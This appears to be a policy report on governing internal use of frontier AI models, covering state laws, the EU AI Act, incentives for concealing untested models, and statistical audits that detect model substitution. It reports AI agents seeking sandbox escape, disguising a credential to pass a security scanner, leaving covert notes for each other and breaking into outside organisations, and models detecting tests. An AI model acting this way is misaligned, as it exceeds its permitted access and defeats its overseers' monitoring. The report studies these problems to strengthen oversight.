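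A company can also announce a model and say nothing about what happens when its staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The public already knew about the model because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. When OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. It looked for ways out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in), where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

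OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses minor. It then restored limited access. By the time OpenAI published its account, the model had been back in use for several weeks.

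All of this comes from OpenAI, which does not say whether any outside evaluator knew about the pause. The company sees the episode as support for starting with limited use and monitoring closely, and it does seem to have noticed the problem and acted on it. But the model that staff got back had different weights and safeguards from the one an evaluator would have tested before the pause. If a rule kept test results valid for as long as the model's name stayed the same, the old result would still have counted despite both changes.

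### Apollo Research's case for governing internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argue that companies will have the most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. Staff may use these systems with fewer safeguards and more permissions than customers get, and may apply them to especially valuable work, above all AI research. Rules that begin at release would therefore not cover the most capable systems when they matter most.

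They concentrate on two dangers. One is that a company unknowingly uses a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues its own goals, to build or check its successors. The model could then gain access and resources without anyone noticing. The other is that a company progresses so fast internally that it gains enough power to threaten democratic institutions before governments know about it.

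Their recommendations are mostly for the companies themselves:

- Test for scheming before internal use begins, as well as before release.
- Decide who may use a highly capable internal system, and for what.
- Set up a board and a separate team to oversee internal deployment.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a report on each system before internal use starts.
- Plan with governments for emergencies.

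Other industries already have rules of this kind. Stix and colleagues found recurring requirements in how governments regulate dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, among other things. These include risk assessment, limits on internal access, and disclosure of safety information to particular parties. These precedents support the general idea of regulating a product before anyone sells it, but they don't settle how often to assess an AI model that its developer may retrain every few weeks.

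The weakest part of the argument in 2025 was the evidence. Stix and colleagues conceded that there was very little public information about how companies used their internal systems, and none showing whether they used them with little scrutiny. OpenAI's account now gives one clear example of a model that passed its developer's tests and then failed in internal use. OpenAI corrected the problem with no outside rule forcing it to, but outsiders only hear about cases that companies choose to publish or that someone else discovers.

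Stix and colleagues also wrote that internal deployment appeared to be ungoverned. Since then, three American states have passed laws that mention it.

### What the state laws require

The main duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to large developers, meaning companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage the risk of catastrophe from internal use. All three laws therefore cover models that a company uses only internally. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

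| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enacted September 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Company registration in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
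| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who may inspect | The act gives nobody this right | The act gives nobody this right | A private auditor, once a year |
| Maximum penalty for a false or missing report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

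The quarterly summaries look like the best chance of learning about model B, but a company only has to send a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the risk from internal use. If it never assessed model B, it has no assessment to summarise. The state could still sue if the company's framework required an assessment, but the company writes that framework itself. The summaries are also confidential. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

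Incident reports would also miss a lot. Apart from cases involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, an incident counts only if a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It must also happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's long-running model once disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner, but it told the user what it was doing, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that this was not deception. None of the three laws makes a pause in internal use reportable in itself.

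All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A fine of this size would do little to deter a company that expected model B to put it ahead of its rivals, though the company might worry more about the publicity.

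New York's law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California would appear to fall outside it. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, and they face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they fail to file it or to correct false information in it. The statement must name the company, its owners and its contacts, and include anything else that the new office in the Department of Financial Services requires. The office can also add reporting duties by regulation. With these powers, it could probably demand a list of internal models without a new law.

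Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside check, an annual independent audit that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The state receives a redacted copy of the report.

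An Illinois auditor could ask for a list of every checkpoint that staff can use, and could argue that the audit is impossible without it. The law doesn't explicitly require the company to provide one. The auditor also doesn't have to look for models that the company left out, because the auditor's task is to judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. If the framework exempts small internal trials, running a model in one is not a violation.

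California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment, and Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of it an open question. The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market or put them into service there. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gave its staff in Dublin an internal coding assistant would therefore seem to fall under the Act.

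The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, and its rules for models refer only to placing them on the market. Apollo Research acknowledges that a company could therefore argue that using a model internally does not trigger the Act. It responds that a model becomes part of a system when people use it, and that the Act arguably covers such internal systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models used for internal processes if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. A company could argue that a model used only to help build its next model meets neither condition.

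The Act also exempts research, testing and development before deployment, and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks the Act otherwise applies to internal deployment. On that reading, a model that runs experiments and also writes code for the company's products would lose the second exemption, because research is no longer its only purpose. It is much harder to say whether the Act covers a model that does only AI research. If all its users work in San Francisco, the company also would not be putting it into service in the Union, although Pistillo notes that the Act can still apply if the system's output is used there.

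The Act's Code of Practice sets out more detailed commitments for companies that sign it. As Pistillo quotes it, signatories assess serious risks throughout a model's life and continue developing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Their report on a model describes how they have used it, including to develop other models, and outlines how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A regulator who learned from such a report that the company was using a second model to improve the first would have good reason to ask about the second. But these commitments apply only to models that the Act already covers. That includes the internal phase of a model headed for the market, but may not include a model that never leaves the company.

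The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, until 2 August 2026. Its guidelines show how it intends to interpret the Act but are not legally binding, so the treatment of internal models may remain uncertain until a court rules on it. In the United States, New York cannot enforce its law before January 2027, and Illinois cannot penalise a missing audit before 2028.

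### Promises a company could keep while running an untested model

If "deployment" means what it does in the state laws, a promise to test before deployment covers no more internal use than a promise to test before release. Under either promise, the forty researchers could keep using the July checkpoint for years without the company testing it. A promise to test before "extensive" internal use is better, but the company decides whether use by forty people is extensive.

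Apollo's definition of internal deployment would cover the forty researchers but not a model that has live tools during training. If the company treats the July checkpoint as the same model as the June one, it can say it has already done the testing.

Anthropic's 14-day promise has a similar weakness. The period starts once Anthropic has finished training a new model. If "finished" means the end of all training, researchers could use an advanced checkpoint for capability research during the last stage, before the 14 days began. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to do this, but the promise as it stands would not rule it out.

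A tighter rule could apply to every checkpoint from a listed training run. The company would have to test a checkpoint before anyone used it for anything except evaluation, and before it could act outside a sealed environment. It would have to test again after a set amount of further training, measured in operations, or after removing a safeguard. Short trials could be exempt if the rule capped the number of users and days. The caps would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies would complain, probably with some justification, about delays to harmless experiments. But a company that gave forty researchers an untested checkpoint for a month would break the rule, whatever it called the checkpoint.

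## Why a company might test one model and run another

Even a tightly worded rule works only if companies choose to follow it or expect to get caught if they don't. No news report or research paper appears to document a frontier company passing a safety test with one model and then covertly deploying another. The closest precedent in AI, a model that Meta entered on a public leaderboard in 2025, did not involve safety.

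The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that companies have been honest, because outsiders have had few ways to notice a swap. It is still some evidence, because departing safety staff might have reported one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI by August 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Neither article mentions a swapped model.

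The concern rests mainly on an argument about incentives. A stronger model is valuable even if only staff can use it. Testing it or holding it back delays the company, and rivals may not wait. The auditor sees only what the company shows it. Each of these claims is open to dispute, but if all are true, a company may benefit from having one model tested while its researchers use a stronger one.

### What a staff-only model is worth

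Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents now do about three days of work for each day worked by its human researchers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. A better model would improve or speed up all of this work.

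The need to earn back the cost of training B does not ensure that a company will sell it and therefore have to submit it for testing. A model that only staff use brings in no revenue itself, but it can help build one that does. The company could use B for four months to build model C, then submit C and never release B. The auditor's reports on A and C would both be accurate, even though B was never tested.

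An untested model could also harm the company that uses it. Transformer describes how a model could quietly sabotage research by fudging numbers or burying inconvenient results. This gives a company a good reason to test B, but no reason to tell an auditor that B exists. Other people also bear some of the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers.

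### What waiting costs

Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. A test before release sets the company back only a little, since evaluators may need only a few weeks and the company's other work continues. A limit on internal use sets it back much more. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers work 1.5 times as fast with B as with A. In a 60-day waiting period, they would do 60 days' worth of work with A instead of 90 with B, a loss of 30 days' worth. With a 90-day wait, the loss would be 45 days' worth. This loss will grow as models take over more of the research.

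Holding back can also benefit a company. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that even more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Anthropic, however, had said a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Freedman also told Axios that market pressures would partly determine how long such efforts last.

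OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra may help explain why nobody has documented a covert swap. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company that can openly release a model after an inconclusive test has little reason to hide one. It has more reason when a test result can block a model or a rule forbids staff to use it. Amodei's November principles would do both, so the record of voluntary testing is a poor guide to how companies would behave under these principles.

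### Rivals, and leaders who want the rule

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the position of rival AI companies to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

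But the heads of these companies say they want a joint slowdown. Altman said he had discussed the need for one with White House officials, and Amodei and Musk have called for one. If they mean it, the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong comparison. The table gives made-up values for how good each outcome is for a company, where higher is better.

| The company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
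|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone is the best outcome | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone is also dangerous | 2.5 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 4, the company should race whatever it expects its rival to do. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, because the company's leaders fear what they might build, they would rather hold back as long as the rival does too. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if they think there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival is complying. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Verification is especially useful here because it gives honest companies the confidence to keep complying.

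Some evidence suggests that company leaders really are afraid. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than one in ten within a decade. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is sceptical. He points out that companies can slow down without anyone's approval, and he sees their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition. His objection is less persuasive if the companies are in an assurance game, since a company could sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. But outsiders can't tell which row of the table describes a particular chief executive, and that may change when a rival pulls ahead.

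### What the auditor sees

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse only what its agents had done between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The relevant behaviour began in May, so their analysis did not cover the earlier events. OpenAI wasn't hiding those events, since it described them in its own report, but a company that wanted to hide model B could limit an audit in the same way.

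Employees could know that B exists without knowing that the auditor has not been told about it. Hundreds of engineers could use B every day and assume that someone had declared it. Only the few people who deal with the auditor would need to know otherwise. This weakens perhaps the most obvious objection, which is that too many employees would know. The objection does have some support, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, with strong precedent.

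### The break-even point

Suppose a company expects to gain an amount *G* by concealing model B. If someone finds out, the company loses that gain and suffers a further loss *L*. If the probability of discovery is *p*, the expected value of concealment is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

This is positive when *G* is greater than *p*(*G* + *L*). Concealment therefore pays, in expectation, when

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

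A company might gain $1 billion from concealment. If the only loss is a $1 million fine, the most the state laws allow for a first violation, the break-even probability of discovery is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Concealment would pay unless discovery was almost certain. If the loss is $2 billion, the break-even probability falls to 33%.

The formula assumes that the company loses its whole gain if the undisclosed model is discovered. If the model was used for research, the company may lose none of the gain, because it keeps what its researchers learned. The expected value is then *G* − *pL*, and the break-even probability of discovery is *G*/*L*. All the figures below are illustrative and assume a gain of $1 billion.

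| Further loss if someone finds out | Break-even if the company loses the gain | Break-even if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.9% | Concealment always pays |
| $2 billion | 33% | 50% |
| $5 billion | 17% | 20% |
| $20 billion | 4.8% | 5% |

A penalty can make up for weak detection, but it has to be very large. If a company would gain $1 billion by running model B and an auditor has only a 10% chance of finding it, the penalty needed to deter the company must exceed $9 billion. That assumes the company loses the gain when caught. If it keeps the gain, the penalty must exceed $10 billion.

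Besides paying fines, a company that is caught might lose customers, be sued by investors and see its executives prosecuted. A 1% fall in the value of a $500 billion company would be a $5 billion loss. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which would expose them to shareholder lawsuits over false statements. The planned sales also gave them more to gain from appearing to be ahead.

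The formula leaves out conscience and respect for the law, which probably keep many people honest whatever the odds. It treats the company as a single person, although a manager may get the bonus while shareholders pay the fine, and prison may deter a manager much more than a penalty deters the company. It also omits harm to other people and the chance that rivals would abandon a pacing agreement once they learned of the breach.

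It also assumes that the company knows *p* and that honest companies are never punished. If the auditor wrongly punished 3% of honest companies, the break-even probability with a $2 billion loss would rise from 33% to about 35%, because a company could be penalized even if it were honest. The probability *p* also grows with time. A secret with a 10% chance of coming out each year has about a 65% chance of coming out within ten years, but that may not deter a company that needs to keep model B secret for only four months.

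### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen shows that a large company can cheat on a safety test for years. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved decided to cheat when they realised that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers. The official test followed a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and kept emissions within the limit during the test, but cut back the emissions controls on the road, where the car could emit up to 40 times the limit.

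Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Prosecutors alleged that engineers explained the software to two senior managers in 2012, and that both managers encouraged them to keep hiding it. According to the Justice Department, the exposure began in March 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published road measurements that differed sharply from the official test results. Volkswagen staff then gave regulators misleading data and explanations for more than 18 months.

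The company admitted the cheating in September 2015 and pleaded guilty in March 2017. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost at about $21 billion, including repairing cars or buying them back. The penalties were therefore about a fifth of the total. An AI company caught using an undeclared model internally would have no customers' products to repair or buy back, so its loss might be closer to the fine.

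Volkswagen would have had difficulty predicting a bill of $21 billion. In 1974 it had paid $120,000 to settle an earlier American complaint about devices that disabled pollution controls. There is no sign that anyone at the company used that figure to estimate the risk, but an estimate based on it would have been too low by a factor of 175,000. Companies can badly underestimate *L*, and a heavy penalty will not deter those that do.

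Volkswagen's case is good evidence that a secret known to many employees may not come out soon. It is weaker evidence about hidden models, because the regulators tested the right car, which behaved differently during the test. The closest AI equivalent is a company that tests model A with safeguards on and then runs it with them off. University researchers could also test a Volkswagen on the road, but outsiders can't test a model that never leaves the company.

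AI models can also behave differently in tests without anyone programming them to. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect a test around half the time. Even if an honest company gives the auditor the exact model it runs, the auditor might see behaviour that staff would not see in daily use.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta's case involved two different models. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed it was the released version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When they tried the public version, they noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

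LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policies. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not mention that the results were for a different model from the one people could download.

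Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said more bluntly that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's AI operation, so he was hardly neutral, but he had worked there for more than a decade.

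Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that LMArena had let some companies test many models privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competitor with models on the same leaderboard.

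To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck, but a company allowed to choose would have published 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated submitting more variants, but their paper is inconsistent about the effect, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

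Selection could distort a safety test in the same way. Suppose each checkpoint of a model has only a 20% chance of passing, partly because the test is noisy. A company that privately tries ten checkpoints has an 89% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.8^10), if the results are independent. If it then runs the checkpoint that passed, the result is genuine but may make the model look safer than it is. If it runs one of the others, it has substituted one model for another. An auditor who sees only the pass can't tell these cases apart, or distinguish either from one in which the company tried a single checkpoint and it passed. Requiring evaluators to record every attempt, as Singh and colleagues recommend for leaderboards, would help, but it would not cover tests that the company ran by itself.

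Meta's leaderboard entry shows that a leading AI company submitted a different model from its public one when it had something to gain and the rules were loose, but not that Meta or anyone else would do this in a safety test, where the rules and consequences would be different. The public could also compare the two versions, which would have been impossible if the second model had existed only inside Meta.

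### Breaches that nobody intends

A company can also run an untested model by accident. Suppose that while evaluators are testing a model, engineers find that it refuses too many harmless requests. They train it a little more, and the company releases the new version. The evaluators' report then describes a version that no customer will use. If the engineers don't tell the people who deal with the evaluators, the company may not realise that it has broken its promise.

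Events in 2026 showed how little companies sometimes knew about their own systems. None of the cases below involved a swapped model.

| What happened | When it began | When the company noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents used a software store as a message board | 12 May | One team noticed around 26 May | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
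| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | April | 24 July | 30 July |

In the message board case, one team knew something that its leaders did not. OpenAI's agents were supposed to use the store only to fetch software, but they started leaving each other notes there. An internal team saw some of this in late May, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July.

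OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack before realising that its own agents were responsible.

On 19 July OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity on its systems. On 20 July, about ten days after the break-in, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were dealing with the same attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* also reports the gap of about ten days.

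Anthropic took longer to notice its own breaches, and looked for them only because of OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations, according to Hamit (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the three models involved was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environments. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the intrusions, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

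If OpenAI had signed a declaration on 15 July that none of its agents had broken into another company, the declaration would have been false, but the person signing it might well have believed it. A false declaration, like a model missing from a list, would not by itself prove concealment.

The break-even formula doesn't apply to these cases, because nobody weighed a gain against a penalty. Penalties can still affect how hard a company looks for breaches, because a law that punishes only the breaches a company knew about gives it a reason not to search. Anthropic halted its security tests on 23 July after seeing suspicious records, and found all three breaches the next day. The evidence had been in its own files, in one case since April.

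A regulator could require companies to review their logs on a fixed schedule and reduce the penalty for breaches they find and report quickly. This would reward companies for looking, but a company deliberately hiding model B could also get the reduced penalty by reporting B as an oversight once an auditor came close to finding it.

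## Checking a public service by querying it

If a model runs behind a public service, outsiders can check for a swap without waiting for the company to report it. Anyone with an account can send questions and see whether the answers look like those of the model the company named. Most research on such checks deals with resellers, which sell access to other developers' models. A reseller can charge for a large model, answer with a small one and keep the difference in cost.

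Much of this work builds on a test from Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Unofficial resellers may be worse. About 46% of those tested in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) failed an identity check, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026). One service sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

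### The steps of an audit

Suppose a company says that its service runs model A. An auditor can test the claim in four steps:

1. Run a trusted copy of A on a set of prompts and save the answers as a reference.
2. Send the same prompts to the service, with the same settings.
3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Raise an alarm only if the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

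Before the audit, the auditor defines "usually" by choosing a false-alarm rate. At a rate of 5%, the test should flag an honest service in no more than one audit in 20.

The null hypothesis, meaning the claim that the auditor tries to disprove, is that *P*_service(*y* | *x*) = *P*_A(*y* | *x*) for every answer *y* and every prompt *x* that the auditor might send. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test compares answers position by position. Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token (a word or part of a word). The test calculates

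*D* = (average *k* within the reference set) + (average *k* within the service's set) − 2 × (average *k* between the sets)

If A produced both sets, answers from different sets resemble each other about as much as answers from the same set, so *D* is close to zero. To estimate how large *D* could be by chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles produce a *D* at least as large as the original, the auditor rejects the claim that the service runs A.

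A service that passes a test may still be running another model, because the auditor may have used too few prompts or the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the test's power, the probability that it flags a service that is running a substitute model.

### Full substitution and dilution

Under full substitution, the company answers every request with model B. It could also send only a share ε of requests to B, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin call dilution. The auditor then receives a mixture:

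*P*_service = (1 − ε)*P*_A + ε*P*_B

The calculation is the same as for sampling a log of jobs. If ε is 1%, the chance that *m* answers all come from A is 0.99^*m*, which falls below 5% at *m* = 299. An auditor who sends 299 queries therefore has a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer from B.

The auditor also has to recognise an answer from B, but B may answer a simple question exactly as A would have. If the auditor can recognise a share *q* of B's answers, the chance of recognising at least one in *m* queries is 1 − (1 − ε*q*)^*m*. If *q* is 10%, 299 queries give only a 26% chance of catching the company, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to raise it to 95%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin put the number of queries needed at ln(1/δ)/(ε*q*), where δ is the auditor's accepted risk of a miss.

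This formula treats a single recognised answer as enough to accuse the company, so it works only if A itself almost never gives an answer that looks like B's. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 299 queries, fewer than about one in 6,000 of A's answers can look like B's. Establishing such a low rate takes a very large reference sample. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculate that 1,000 reference answers can support an audit of at most 16 queries, and 10,000 can support 166. On the same basis, 299 queries would take about 18,000 reference answers, none of which could look like B's.

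If some of A's answers look suspicious, the auditor has to detect a higher share of suspicious answers than A alone would produce. Suppose 2% of A's answers and 50% of B's look suspicious. At ε = 10%, the overall share rises from 2% to 6.8%, and the auditor needs about 200 queries to detect the increase with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. At ε = 1%, the share rises only to 2.48%, and the auditor needs roughly 10,000 queries.

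### Which substitutes the tests can recognise

The number of B's answers an auditor can recognise depends mostly on how closely B resembles A. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked mainly at a very close substitute, a copy of A with rounded (quantised) weights.

In one study, researchers trained classifiers (programs that learn to sort texts) on 10,000 answers from each of the original and quantised versions of four open models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B. The classifiers identified which version had written an answer with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with about 80% accuracy.

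Cai and colleagues also ran Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test on mixtures of answers from original and quantised models, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy of a 70B Llama model, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when all the answers came from the quantised copy.

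Other approaches had different weaknesses. When the researchers asked models what they were, the models usually gave their family and developer, but rarely their size or precision. Models also usually claimed to be Llama when a hidden instruction told them to. Original and quantised copies scored almost the same on standard test questions. A provider can also recognise well-known questions and send them to the real model.

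Log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token, give the auditor much more information than text does. But the provider decides whether to supply them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic returned none.

A quantised copy is hard to detect, and tests do better when B is a different model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin developed IRIS, a method that prompts a service for random digits, numbers or short strings. Models produce some of these more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. IRIS first collects answers from A and from likely substitutes, then trains a program on 179 features of the text, such as how often each symbol appears and how often it repeats. Before sending any queries to the suspect service, IRIS also calculates how many the audit will need.

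The researchers tested IRIS on 17 commercial models, which gave 272 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute. They made the mixtures themselves, so they knew the correct result. They excluded 54 combinations because the substitute's individual answers were too hard to recognise. The table gives average results for the other 218, with 80 queries per audit.

| Share of answers from the substitute | Share of audits that raised an alarm |
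|---|---|
| 0% (honest service) | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

Full substitution was much easier to detect. With eight queries, a substitute's answers looked more suspicious than an honest service's in about 99% of comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also give a figure of about 32 queries for 10% dilution, but it comes from a similar comparison, so a test with a fixed false-alarm rate might not catch the service after 32 queries.

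The averages also obscure some poor results. The test wrongly flagged one honest model in 56% of its audits for one substitute, although a stricter version reduced the worst case to 39%. In a separate experiment, IRIS set the number of queries to give 90% power at 30% dilution, but it reached that target for only 18% of the combinations, and average power was 73%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to small calibration samples of about 33 answers each, which an auditor could enlarge at some cost.

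The 54 excluded combinations matter more for safety. Some involved models whose answers were not distinctive, but others involved close relatives, such as two models in the GPT-4 series. A company hiding a model from an auditor would probably hide a close relative of the one it had submitted.

### Honest services that look suspicious

The same weights can give different answers on different services. One cause is rounding differences between chips, which can also trigger false alarms on accurate logs. Providers also choose the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may exclude unlikely tokens or penalise repetition. Many add a system prompt, which gives the model instructions that the user doesn't see. Providers often don't publish these choices.

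These differences cause many false alarms. Cai and colleagues set two open models to choose the most likely token every time, which should remove the randomness, and sent them 100 prompts. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared several providers of one open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in quantisation and low-level software. An auditor checking whether a service is running the model that passed a safety test would usually regard such a difference as a false alarm, though a customer who paid for full precision might call it cheating.

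*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by testing a broader null hypothesis. It defines a list *C* of legitimate ways to serve model A, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. The null hypothesis, which statisticians call composite, is that *P*_service = *P*_(A,*c*) for at least one configuration *c* in *C*.

Their method relies on a difference between honest variation and dilution. A change of temperature shifts all the answers a little, while dilution leaves most answers alone and adds a few that are very unlike A's. The audit has four steps:

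1. The auditor sends *N* prompts and runs a trusted copy of A to calculate how improbable each returned answer is. The score *z* measures this in standard deviations from what A would typically produce.
2. The auditor adjusts the temperature used in the calculation until the average *z* is as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still have *z* above 3. This count is *K*.
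4. The auditor accepts the service if *K* ≤ τ and flags it if *K* > τ.

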